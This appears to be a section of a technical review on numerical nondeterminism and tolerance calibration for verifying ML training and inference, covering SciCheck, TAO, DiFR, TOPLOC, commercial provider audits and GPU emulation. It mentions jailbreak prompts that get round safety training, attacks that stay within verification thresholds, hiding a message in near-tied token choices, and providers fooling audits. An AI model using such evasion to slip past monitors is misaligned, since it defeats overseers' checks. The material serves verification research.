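*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tests how much training amplifies one small difference when no further noise is added. It compares pairs of short, fully deterministic training runs that differ only in a slight change to one initial weight. The trained networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions. Changes made later in training led to less disagreement. Summers and Dinneen (2021) similarly found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that all the sources of nondeterminism they tested made trained models differ by about the same amount, which they attribute to the instability of training itself.

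Checking short segments is still the right approach because training amplifies small differences, not because of the entropy of the noise. Removing most of the noise only delays divergence. If differences grow by 10% per step, making the initial difference 1,000 times smaller delays divergence by only about 73 steps. A long run can be repeated exactly only if every difference is removed, as Li and colleagues did across different numbers and types of GPUs.

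### Older studies of complete runs

Other early studies compared only the finished models. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on three NVIDIA GPUs (P100, V100 and RTX5000) and on Google's TPUv2 chip. They usually trained ten models per setting, or five for ImageNet, a large photo collection. They fixed all random seeds and left the arithmetic nondeterministic in one setting, and varied the seeds with deterministic arithmetic in another.

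For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two models trained with the same seed but nondeterministic arithmetic disagreed on 14.68% of test images, while two trained with different seeds and deterministic arithmetic disagreed on 14.89%. Mean accuracy was 76.6% in both settings, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. Combining both kinds of randomness raised the disagreement only slightly or not at all, which again suggests that either kind alone is enough to make two runs differ almost as much as they can.

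The study measures how much repeated runs vary on each type of accelerator, not how much models trained on a V100 differ from those trained on a P100. The V100 showed the most variation from nondeterministic arithmetic, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest this may be because it has more arithmetic units. The evidence for this is weak, because the study compares three GPU types that also differ in other ways. On the TPUv2, models trained with the same seed did not vary in accuracy, because the chip is deterministic by design.

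Even on a deterministic chip, results can depend on the order of addition. In another TPU experiment, Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and changed only their order between runs. In exact arithmetic, reordering the images would not change the gradient, but the trained models made different predictions.

They also measured how much deterministic kernels slow the computation. On a P100, ten common networks took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long with deterministic kernels. For a test network with large 7 by 7 filters, the factor was 7.46 on the P100, 2.41 on the V100 and 1.96 on the T4. The deterministic setting restricts the software to fewer kernels, and the fastest one is often not among them. A verifier who demands exact repetition may therefore slow some provers a lot and others hardly at all.

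All these experiments used TensorFlow 2.4.1, CUDA 11 and cuDNN 8, so they can't be used to measure the effect of changing library versions. Pham and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied the randomness that deep-learning libraries introduce. According to Zhuang and colleagues, Pham's group used a single type of hardware and found the largest variance with LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. Comparing different libraries would not isolate the effect of an update either, because two libraries differ far more than two versions of the same library do.

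### Language models trained again from the same seed

In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues reported much larger repetitions in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They asked whether a prompt that gets round one model's safety training also works on another model trained in the same way. They took a model with a billion weights from DataDecide, a public collection of language models, and repeated its training twice, for 69,369 steps each time.

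They rebuilt the training settings and confirmed that the initial weights matched the original exactly. They could not match the GPU type, since they used H200s, or the exact library versions. In shorter runs, they also compared repetitions on their own machines. All distances here are relative L2 distances between weights:

| Weights in the model | Runs compared | Step | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
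| 1 billion | same seed, same machine | 1 | 0.0000025 |
| 1 billion | same seed, same machine | 100 | 0.019 |
| 1 billion | same seed, two machines with the same GPU model | 100 | 0.020 |
| 150 million | same seed, both on H200s | 1,250 | 1.12 |
| 150 million | same seed, H200 rerun and original | 1,250 | 1.15 |
| 150 million | different seeds | 1,250 | 1.41 |
| 1 billion | same seed, H200 rerun and original | 69,369 | 1.34 |
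| 1 billion | different seeds | 69,369 | 1.42 |

The weights already differed between runs after one training step on the same machine. Chang and colleagues had not turned on any determinism setting. They name the backward pass of attention as a possible cause but did not isolate the cause. Moving to another machine with the same GPU model made almost no further difference.

Between steps 1 and 100, the distance grew about 7,600-fold. Independent errors of constant size would add up to only ten times the first error over 100 steps, because they partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Training often starts with a low learning rate that rises over the first steps, which would make later errors larger. But even if the error at step 100 were 100 times the error at step 1, independent errors would add up to only about 580 times the first one. Most of the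 growth therefore seems to come from later steps amplifying earlier errors.

The distances of 1.41 and 1.42 are about what unrelated weight vectors would give. Two vectors of equal length that point in unrelated directions form a right angle, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, times their length. The repeated billion-weight model ended 94% as far from the original as models with different seeds are from each other. Its weights still pointed slightly in the same direction as the original's, with a cosine of 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for different seeds.

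This limit makes it hard to see how much the change of GPU and library versions contributed. At step 1,250, the distances of 1.12 and 1.15 are almost equal, but run-to-run nondeterminism alone had already brought the weights most of the way to the limit. A comparison after one step could have shown a difference between the two causes, but the original developers did not publish weights from that early.

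### Different weights, similar losses

The finished models performed almost equally well. Chang and colleagues measured their loss on eleven collections of text outside the training data. The two repetitions had average losses of 2.6489 and 2.6522, and the three original models with different seeds averaged 2.6551. The repetitions differed by 0.0033, about a quarter of the standard deviation between seeds (0.0125).

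Very different weights can give similar losses. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two identical hidden units after multiplying one by a weight of 1 and the other by a weight of 5. Swapping the two weights leaves the sum unchanged, but the relative L2 distance between (1, 5) and (5, 1) is 1.11. Real runs from the same seed don't simply swap units, but they can reach different solutions of about the same quality.

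Models with similar losses can behave differently on individual prompts. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model, after safety training, complied with each of 3,212 prompts designed to get round its refusals. These rates correlated at 0.985 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.844 between models from separate runs with the same seed, and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds. Repeating a run from its seed therefore reproduced its average quality but few of the weaknesses specific to that run.

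Differences between repeated runs also show up later in the loss than in the weights. The weights differed from step 1, but the losses, logged to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26.

Chang and colleagues set a tolerance that was far too strict because they had not first measured how much honest runs differ. Before repeating the large model's training, they tested their settings on a model with 150 million weights. They required its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to stay within 1% of the original's on each text collection. The largest difference was 4.7% during training and 2.0% at the end. They then trained a second copy for 7,500 steps, and their own two runs differed by 2.6 to 15.6%.

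A tolerance based on one pair of runs was also unreliable. Chang and colleagues were looking for a faster way to divide fine-tuning among GPUs. They ran the old layout twice for 50 steps, noted the largest difference in loss, and accepted a new layout if its loss differed from each run's by no more than 1.25 times that amount. One layout, ZeRO-2, failed clearly, with a loss above the old runs' at 44 of 48 steps, so it may have changed more than the order of addition. But when they later ran two copies of the old layout at once on the same GPUs, both also failed. With only one reference pair, they couldn't tell whether sharing the GPUs had affected training or the tolerance was too narrow.

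Fine-tuning diverged less than training from scratch. When Chang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of one model with the same seed, the weights ended 6.4 apart in L2 distance, compared with 34.3 when the examples came in a different order. Switching from the old layout to ZeRO-1, which they adopted, gave distances of 7.4 to 8.1 for models built on the same base model. Most of this distance could come from run-to-run nondeterminism rather than the layout, but they repeated the run with the old layout only once.

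### One disputed segment

Suppose a prover and a verifier disagree about steps 35,000 to 35,050 of a run like this one. The verifier has to start from the prover's recorded weights at step 35,000. If it started from the initial weights instead, its own weights at step 35,000 would be about 94% as far from the prover's as the weights of a model trained with a different seed, and that difference would hide an error in the next 50 steps. Comparing the final losses would not help either, since a prover could skip 50 of 69,369 steps with little effect on the loss.

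The final distance between honest runs can't set the threshold for this check, because it includes errors amplified over the whole run. Full runs are informative about single segments mainly when they match exactly. If two configurations produce the same bits at every checkpoint, a verifier has good reason to require an exact match between them. If they don't, the verifier can measure how the error grows from several recorded checkpoints and choose a segment length at which it is still small. Error may grow differently at step 35,000 than over the first 100 steps of a new model, because the learning rate and the shape of the loss are different.

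*SciCheck* describes a tolerance for segments of 50 steps. The verifier trains its own reference model, repeats segments of that training and measures each error relative to the distance the weights moved during the segment. The tolerance is then

δ = max(10 × largest measured error, 0.0001).

For example, if the largest error among the verifier's segments is 0.02, the tolerance is 0.2. The minimum of 0.0001 applies when the repetitions are exact or nearly so. To check a prover, the verifier repeats ten randomly chosen segments and requires all ten errors to be below δ.

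The factor of ten is a safety margin, but the largest error varied between reference runs. For a small convolutional network whose GPU kernels were not repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Even 0.84 is low enough to detect a prover who skips a whole segment. But one verifier with a tolerance of 0.65 accepted a segment in which the prover had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, because the error was 0.58.

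Other tolerances were too strict despite the margin. For convolutional networks with about 300,000 weights, the segment check rejected three of 45 honest runs. When the verifiers trained new reference models, the check rejected none. The result therefore depended on which single run the verifier used for calibration.

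## Reference sets collected by verification systems

The designers of a verification system need to know how large a discrepancy to expect from an honest prover using any acceptable configuration. A factor experiment measures only the effect of changing one setting, so the designers instead run several acceptable configurations, pool the discrepancies and set an acceptance threshold from the pool.

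Suppose results differ by at most 0.02 between an A100 and an H100, 0.03 between an A100 and an RTX 4090, and 0.05 between an H100 and an RTX 4090. A verifier that accepts all three GPUs can base its threshold on the largest difference, 0.05, without knowing whether tensor cores, tile sizes or exponentials caused it. Pooling the differences also captures the effect of several settings changing together. However, it doesn't show how the 0.05 will change when someone updates a library or adds a fourth GPU.

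### Thresholds for every operator

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) calibrates thresholds for single operators, the steps of a network, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. Its networks have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. In its system, the prover publishes a result that anyone may recompute. If the two outputs differ by more than the threshold, a dispute begins. The two sides divide the network into parts, find the first part whose outputs differ too much, and divide that part again until a single operator remains. A committee can then rerun that operator and vote on the prover's result.

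The calibration has five steps:

1. Run the network on the same 50 inputs on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100, and store the output of every operator.
2. Compare the outputs element by element for each of the six pairs of GPUs, recording absolute and relative differences. With 50 inputs, this makes 300 comparisons per operator.
3. Reduce each comparison to 22 percentiles of the differences, from the 1st to the 100th.
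4. For each percentile, keep the largest value found in any of the 300 comparisons.
5. Multiply these values by a safety factor of 3.

For example, if the largest median difference in any comparison is 0.000005, the threshold for the median is 0.000015. A prover has to stay within the thresholds at every percentile, which is stricter than a limit on the largest difference alone. If honest outputs typically differ by 10⁻⁶ but a single element differs by 10⁻³, a limit on the largest difference would let a dishonest prover change every element by 10⁻³. Yao and colleagues use percentiles instead of a separate limit for each element because the shape of an operator's output can vary with the input.

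They also checked whether 50 inputs give stable values. They added the inputs one at a time and followed the running median of the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. For nine out of ten operators, this median changed by at most about 5% over the last ten inputs, and leaving out any single input changed it by at most 2%. These checks don't show that 50 inputs were enough for the thresholds, because the thresholds come from the maximum over all inputs, which can keep growing after the median has settled.

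All runs used FP32 with TF32 and autotuning off and deterministic library settings, so the pool mainly captures differences between GPU models. Yao and colleagues warn that new devices, kernels or library versions can push honest results past the thresholds, and they recommend recalibrating when this happens. The jump of 1 to 5% that Cankaya reported between two CUDA versions suggests the warning is justified.

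### A flat error profile in FP32

The average difference between GPUs was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and, apart from isolated spikes, stayed about the same from the first operators to the last. If each GPU continued from its own earlier results, this shows that errors hardly build up with depth. But Yao and colleagues may have given every GPU identical inputs at each operator, in which case errors could not have accumulated and a flat profile would be expected.

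Yao and colleagues seem to have let each GPU continue from its own results, though they do not state this outright. Their formulas compare an operator's outputs when each GPU is given the same input to the whole network. If so, the thresholds include differences from earlier operators.

In the last stage of a dispute, the committee repeats one operator on inputs that both sides have accepted, so any difference between honest runs comes only from that operator's rounding. Thresholds that also allow for differences from earlier operators are looser than necessary for this stage.

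The flat profile is compatible with Cankaya's finding that the error between two CUDA versions accumulated across layers, because Yao and colleagues changed the GPU instead and used a different measure. FP32 is also far more precise than the 16-bit formats most language models run in. Its rounding steps are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times smaller than BF16's.

Multiplying the FP32 thresholds by 65,536 would not produce valid BF16 thresholds. In the first layers of a BF16 network, two GPUs usually round an element to the same number and occasionally differ by a full rounding step. If 2% of the elements differ during calibration, the 95th percentile of the differences is zero, and so is the threshold, which is three times that percentile. An honest prover with differences in 6% of the elements would then fail, because its 95th percentile would be above zero. Using this method in BF16 would require a new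 calibration and a minimum tolerance like the one *SciCheck* sets for training segments.

### Worst-case bounds

A verifier can also calculate how far rounding could move a result, without running any reference replicas. For a sum computed with k additions, Yao and colleagues use the standard bound

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ku / (1 − ku) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + …),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. With 4,096 additions, the factor in front of the bracket is about 0.00024. This allows for the unlikely case that every rounding error is as large as possible and points in the same direction. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, a factor of about 4u√k is enough with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 additions, that is 0.000015, or 16 times less.

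Real discrepancies in transformers are smaller still. For Qwen3-8B, the measured errors of most operators were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The gap was similar for BERT-large, an older language model, but for the image classifier ResNet-152, the measured errors and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵. The paper's headline claim that measured thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than theoretical bounds therefore applies only to the two transformers.

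The bounds cover even GPUs that the verifier has never tested, provided that those GPUs round as IEEE 754 prescribes. FP32 arithmetic meets this condition when TF32 is off. Tensor cores do not, so BF16 inference would need different bounds.

### False alarms and room for attack

Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 honest inputs through the system, and it raised no disputes, even without the safety factor of 3. This mainly tests the threshold for the network's final output, because a dispute begins only when that output differs too much. The result is weaker evidence about the thresholds for the thousands of earlier operators.

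Stricter rules produce some false alarms. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, calibrated tolerances for testing whether GPU kernels are correct by recording the largest error in each test of a correct kernel, taking the 95th percentile of these errors and multiplying it by 1.5. These tolerances detected 82.4% of faulty results, up from 73.2% with tolerances that programmers had picked by hand, but they also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct results, while the hand-picked tolerances rejected none. Sarkar used only one GPU model, an RTX 3060, and measured errors against an FP64 reference, so the tolerances do not account for differences between GPUs.

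A wide tolerance gives a dishonest prover more freedom. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows all the thresholds. The attacker adds a small change to the output of many operators, keeps each change within its threshold, and tries to make the model select a different token or class. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when they were tripled. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against theoretical bounds that assume independent errors.

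The zero result offers limited reassurance because the attacker's targets were usually far behind the leading token. Yao and colleagues divided all tokens into five groups by their distance from the leading token and drew one target at random from each. For Qwen3-8B, the leading token's average advantage over the target ranged from roughly 18 logit units in the nearest group to 25 in the farthest. The attack reduced this advantage by about 2 units with the safety factor of 3 and by about 0.8 without it.

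Two tokens in a near-tie are often less than 0.25 apart, so an attacker who only wants to swap them might succeed without exceeding any threshold. Such swaps could be enough to hide a message in a model's choice of words.

### Scoring sampled tokens

Verifying intermediate tensors requires a prover who discloses them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method that needs only the generated tokens, the model's weights and the random seed. Services usually sample tokens at random instead of decoding greedily. The inference engine vLLM does this by adding a random number to each logit and selecting the token with the highest sum:

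zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is the random number, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers matter. The seed determines all the random numbers, so if the prover and verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers and any remaining disagreement comes from the logits.

The verifier runs the prover's finished text through prefill once and works out which token it would have selected at each position. If it agrees with the prover, the score for that position is zero. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two tokens in the verifier's calculation. Suppose the verifier computes logits of 12.5 for "red" and 12.4375 for "blue", and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, adding these to the logits gives 12.6 and 12.6375, so the verifier selects "blue". If the prover reported "red", the score is 0.0375. Rounding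 could easily explain a gap that small, but a score of 5 would be much harder to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues used vLLM in BF16 on one H200 as the verifier's reference. They generated texts of up to 512 tokens for 2,000 prompts with this configuration and four others that they considered honest. Three of the others ran vLLM on one A100, four A100s with tensor parallelism, and four H200s with tensor parallelism. The fourth ran Transformers on one H200. For each configuration, the verifier scored roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens per model. The following table also includes two dishonest provers. One stored the attention key and value vectors (the KV cache) in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the other used 4-bit weights.

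| Prover's configuration | Llama 3.1 8B: matching tokens | Llama 3.1 8B: 99.9th percentile of scores | Qwen3-30B-A3B: matching tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 99.9th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, same as verifier | 99% | 0.12 | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| Four H200s | 99% | 0.14 | 98% | 0.72 |
| One A100 | 99% | 0.12 | 97% | 4.02 |
| Four A100s | 99% | 0.15 | 98% | 0.75 |
| One H200, Transformers | 99% | 0.12 | 95% | 5.24 |
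| Dishonest: FP8 KV cache | 97% | 1.11 | 96% | 1.80 |
| Dishonest: 4-bit weights | 92% | 2.69 | 93% | 3.07 |

The paper reports that over 98% of tokens matched for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but not for every configuration of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most tokens matched even when the prover used the wrong seed (76% for Llama and 85% for Qwen3-30B-A3B), because at most positions one token is so likely that the random numbers rarely matter.

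For Llama, an honest prover with the verifier's exact configuration still disagreed with the verifier on about 1% of tokens, most likely because the prover generated the text in decode while the verifier replayed it in prefill. Using a different GPU model, tensor parallelism or another engine did not noticeably increase the disagreement. This supports the idea that one change in the order of addition replaces most of the rounding errors, so further changes add little. However, the test is coarse because it detects only differences that change a token.

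The result for Transformers is compatible with that of Wimbauer and colleagues, who could identify an inference engine from about ten answers, because a classifier can recognise an engine by small, regular differences. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Transformers the same sampling procedure as vLLM, which removed one possible difference between the two engines.

### Why Qwen3-30B-A3B varied more

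Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its honest configurations differed much more from one another. The GPU model can't fully explain the clear change that Karvonen and colleagues observed between the H200 and the A100, because four A100s matched the verifier about as well as four H200s did. Only the single A100 stood out, with a 99.9th percentile more than five times that of the four A100s.

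Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the architecture or the software is responsible. Xin found in training that a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. This would make mixture-of-experts models more sensitive, but it should affect one A100 and four A100s alike. A feature of the single-A100 setup, such as the kernel vLLM selected for the experts, is therefore a plausible cause. The pooled data aren't enough to settle the question, because Karvonen and colleagues neither recorded which kernels ran nor varied them separately.

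### What a wider pool can no longer detect

The choice of honest configurations determines which kinds of cheating the verifier can detect. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their detector for Qwen3-30B-A3B with three pools and allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what the detector could find when it averaged the scores of up to 10,000 tokens:

| Honest configurations in the pool | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | FP8 KV cache | 4-bit weights or wrong seed |
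|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on one H200 | detected | detected | detected |
| vLLM on one or four H200s or A100s | missed | detected | detected |
| The same, plus Transformers | missed | difficult to detect | detected |

A prover who raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 gives the random numbers 10% more weight, which changes the selected token only where two sums are close. The 99.9th percentile of the resulting scores is 0.21. This change is detectable on matched hardware, where the honest value is 0.01, but not in a pool that includes the single A100, whose value is 4.02.

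The detector still recognises larger deviations in the vLLM pool, but some require more text. It identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 1,000 tokens, but needed between 3,000 and 10,000 for the FP8 cache. Karvonen and colleagues achieved this by capping extreme scores before averaging, so that a few very large values from an honest A100 could not dominate the result. The best cap depends on the model and the kind of cheating.

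They left Transformers out of their main pool because its discrepancies were about as large as those from the FP8 cache, which they wanted to detect. The single A100 is also a doubtful case by this standard. They kept it in the pool, although its 99th percentile was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for the FP8 cache and 2.26 for Transformers. The verifier can't settle such cases with statistics and has to choose whether to accept a correct but unusual implementation, which also means accepting some deviations of the same size.

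Pooling can also distribute false alarms unfairly. Suppose four honest configurations contribute equally to a pool, and the threshold rejects 1% of honest batches. If all the rejected batches come from the noisiest configuration, an honest prover who uses it faces a false-alarm rate of 4%. A dishonest prover with a quieter configuration can deviate noticeably before reaching the threshold. If the verifier knows which configuration the prover used, it can avoid both problems by setting a separate threshold for each configuration.

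The 1% also applies only to configurations in the pool. Karvonen and colleagues used half of their tokens for calibration and half for testing, but both halves came from the same configurations. The test therefore doesn't show how often the detector would reject an honest prover whose GPU or engine is missing from the pool.

Verification also requires more data when the prover and verifier use different hardware. In a second method, the prover sends compressed versions of its activations. With H200s on both sides, the verifier needed about 0.28 bytes per token to detect the FP8 cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly. With an A100 prover and an H200 verifier, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much. This model's unusual behaviour on a single A100 may explain part of the increase.

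For practical use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest replacing the pool with one reference configuration and a deliberate disturbance. For example, the verifier turns on the FP8 cache, measures how much the scores change, and accepts any difference up to that size. This is much simpler, but the threshold reflects what the verifier is willing to tolerate, and honest provers may vary more or less than that. For Llama, the 99.9th percentile with the FP8 cache was about nine times the honest value, so the threshold would be generous. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the threshold would reject an honest prover who uses Transformers.

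### One threshold for all models

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a single set of thresholds for all models and hardware. The prover records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer in compressed form. The verifier recomputes them, counts how many exponents differ and, where the exponents agree, calculates the mean and median difference between the significands. It accepts the result if at most 38 exponents differ, the mean is at most 10 and the median is at most 8.

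The verifier treats exponents separately because a tiny difference can change them. In BF16, the next number above 3.984375 is 4. Rounding up from one to the other raises the exponent and resets the significand from its highest value to its lowest, so comparing the significands alone would make this small difference look like a huge error.

Ong and colleagues generated and checked texts on an A100, one RTX 4090 and two RTX 4090s, and with the FlashAttention, SDPA and FlexAttention implementations of attention. In the worst honest results, between 12 and 28 of 128 exponents differed. Some exponents differed even when both sides used the same setup, because the prover used decode and the verifier used prefill. The errors also grew with the token's position in the text.

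The limit of 38 is well above the worst value of 28. But Ong and colleagues chose it after seeing these measurements, so the measurements aren't an independent test of it.

A single limit has to be loose enough for honest runs of the most variable model, on the most different pair of GPUs, at the latest tokens in a text. If honest provers of one model never exceed five differing exponents at the start of a text, a prover who changes the number format and produces 20 is clearly abnormal for that model but still far below the limit of 38. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between FP8 and BF16 is small and that their method has difficulty with subtle changes.

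The recorded values contain enough information to detect some of these changes. Karvonen and colleagues collected the same kind of record but calibrated a separate detector for each model. The detector for Llama 3.1 8B detected the FP8 cache almost perfectly from about 0.6 bytes per token. The one for Qwen3-30B-A3B needed a similar amount on matched H200s, but 32 bytes per token with an A100 prover and an H200 verifier. Much of the problem therefore comes from the universal threshold, and setting a separate threshold for each model and pair of configurations would make the method much more sensitive.

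A coarse limit can still be useful when the main concern is a prover who skips most of the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on text generated by untrusted machines around the world. The project used TOPLOC to check this text up to 100 times faster than it was generated. The verifier can check a random sample and penalize failures, because the machines' operators don't know which texts it will check.

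### Commercial services

In all these tests, the researchers knew which configurations were honest. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B without knowing the providers' configurations. They sent each provider 2,000 prompts at temperature zero (greedy decoding), so they needed no shared seed. They replayed about 500,000 tokens per provider on their own BF16 reference and compared each provider's average score with the average scores of four configurations they had run themselves: BF16, FP8 weights, FP8 KV cache and 4-bit weights.

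Groq scored between the BF16 and FP8-cache configurations, which fits its advertised service. Silicon Flow, which advertises FP8, scored near the FP8 configuration. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, meaning their outputs deviated more from the reference.

A low score over 500,000 tokens means that a provider's text follows the reference closely, so the provider is probably running something very similar, at least for these requests. Groq runs models on chips of its own design, unlike any hardware in the reference set, so a low score does not require matching hardware.

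High scores are harder to interpret. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template (the fixed text a service places around a user's message) with an older system prompt. The text preceding the response therefore differed between the provider's model and the verifier's. Teacher forcing can't correct this, because it fixes only the text that the verifier can see. Karvonen and colleagues think the template explains much of the deviation, but they did not measure how much. A different template changes the specified computation, so the resulting deviation is not an honest numerical discrepancy, although the provider may have acted in good faith.

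A verifier also can't identify a provider's GPU, library version or batch size from the scores. Several combinations of settings can give the same average, and for Llama, changing the GPU model or the number of GPUs had hardly any effect on the scores even in the controlled tests. To find out whether a high score comes from a template, a bug or compressed weights, the verifier has to ask the provider or reproduce each possibility on its own hardware.

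The verifier also needs a reference that matches what the provider has promised. The software package *token difr* can audit several services at once, and its example for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights includes three providers listed as using FP8. If the verifier compared them with a BF16 reference, their scores would be higher even if they ran the model exactly as described.

The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* notes that a test at temperature zero does not require the provider's cooperation. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests, answer them with the full model and use a cheaper one for all other requests. To check ordinary requests at other temperatures, the verifier needs the provider's random seeds and exact sampling procedure. With these and a log of the requests, it can also check answers long after delivery.

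## Tracing differences to their exact cause

A pool of reference runs shows how far honest results differ, but not why. Researchers have traced some differences to their cause in two ways. One is to write a program that follows every addition and rounding step of the original computation, then check whether it predicts every bit. The other is to remove one suspected source of difference and check whether the results become identical. Success with either method shows that the differences were systematic, because a random influence would have left some bits unexplained.

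Checking for exact matches is a demanding test when it covers many numbers. If an unknown influence changed only one number in a million, a comparison of 71 million numbers would show about 71 mismatches. Removing a source of differences is informative only if nothing else changes, but something else did change when Suliman and colleagues turned autotuning off.

*A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs the order in which the software library NumPy adds a list of numbers on the CPU of one Apple computer. Within a block of 128 numbers, for instance, NumPy keeps eight running totals. A program that follows the reconstructed order returns the same bits as NumPy.

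*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) identifies a source of differences by removing it. The program llama.cpp compressed the same language model on an x86 and an ARM processor, and the resulting files differed for three of four compression formats. The files were identical for all four when the compiler was set not to fuse multiplications and additions.

### Reconstructing tensor-core arithmetic

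*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tests the order in which tensor cores add by multiplying 16 by 16 matrices, where each output number is the sum of 16 products and a starting value. The test sets some of these 17 terms to values of about a million that cancel exactly, and the others to about a millionth. A tensor core loses a tiny term if it adds it in the same step as a large one, so the tiny terms survive only if the large ones make up a complete group that the hardware adds first.

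The tests confirmed Khattak and Mikaitis's finding that the A100 adds eight products at a time and the H100 adds sixteen. They also showed that the starting value is part of the first group. Further tests revealed how many digits the GPUs keep and how they round. A CPU program that follows these steps matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications.

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used similar tests to model eight generations of NVIDIA GPUs and two of AMD's. The researchers checked every matrix instruction on more than a million random inputs and found no mismatch between the models and the GPUs.

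Badash and colleagues also found that the A100's generation and the L40S's use the same arithmetic. This supports the view that the distance Cankaya measured between these two GPUs has another cause, such as the choice of kernel. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the RTX 3060, a consumer Ampere card, matches the A100's arithmetic too (*Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers*, 2025). The A40 is closely related to the RTX 3060, so its distance from the A100 probably doesn't come from the tensor cores either.

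*Hawkeye* reports a sum of four products for which the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020. According to the paper's reconstruction, both GPUs should return 0 if they add the four products in one step, so the A100 probably ran a kernel that arranged the sum differently.

Badash and colleagues write that a verifier needs to know only which GPU the prover used. That is true of a single tensor-core instruction, but a large matrix multiplication consists of many of these, and the kernel determines their order. The researchers tested the program on their own kernels, so the results don't show that it can reproduce a cuBLAS multiplication. They also leave attention and complete networks to future work.

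### Predicting every bit of a language model

Cankaya took the step from single instructions to a whole network with an emulator, a program that reproduces a GPU's results on an ordinary CPU. It runs the language model Qwen3-4B and models each source of rounding separately:

- For tensor cores, it uses the models by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues. It cuts off the same digits as the hardware.
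- For exponentials, square roots and reciprocals, it looks up the GPU's own answers. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the exponential instruction and stored the results in a table of 4 GB.
- For longer sums, it follows the order of the particular kernel and rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a result to memory. In normalisation, this order changes between versions of PyTorch.
- For attention, it reproduces FlashAttention-2 block by block. It even copies a case in which the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition.

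Emulation also depends on which kernel the GPU ran. Cankaya first used CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library with public source code, and then cuBLAS, whose source code is not public. cuBLAS has a function that reports which kernel it would select for a given matrix shape. Cankaya queried it for the shapes in the model and stored the results in a separate catalogue for each GPU model. The choices followed no obvious pattern, but all the catalogued kernels used one of four summation orders. A catalogue of several hundred thousand shapes takes up only a few megabytes.

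With CUTLASS kernels, the emulator predicted every number in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that follows attention, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For a text of 8,000 tokens, some intermediate results contained 78 million numbers each. In an attention block on the A100, with a text of 4,000 tokens, none of 71 million numbers differed. Cankaya also ran the complete 36-layer network on the A100 for texts of 32 and 250 tokens and found no mismatches.

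With cuBLAS kernels and the catalogue, the emulator was exact on the A100 and L40S at all four text lengths tested, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100, it failed at 100 tokens and got 37.9% of the numbers in one matrix multiplication wrong. cuBLAS had selected a kernel from a secret family called nvjet, which the emulator doesn't model. Cankaya found such kernels mainly for texts below 250 tokens.

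The choice of kernel can also change results on a single GPU. On the L40, with 8,000 tokens, the CUTLASS and cuBLAS versions agreed in every step of the feed-forward block up to its last matrix multiplication. There, 37.6% of the numbers differed, typically by one or two units in the last place. The GPU and the inputs were the same, so the kernel must have caused the difference.

Cankaya's emulator covers only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Cankaya inspected the code of a mixture-of-experts model and found no operation that would need a new kind of arithmetic, but did not emulate such a model. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA GPUs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* provides part of what an AMD version would need, but someone would still have to reconstruct AMD's kernels and how its libraries select them. The emulator doesn't cover training either,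 where atomic additions in the backward pass can make the order of addition unpredictable.

Speed is another obstacle to emulation. Cankaya proposes that a verifier emulate the computations for 3,200 randomly chosen texts per day, each 6,000 tokens long. If a prover misreports 0.1% of its records, this sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could do the arithmetic alone, but that emulation would require at least ten times as many.

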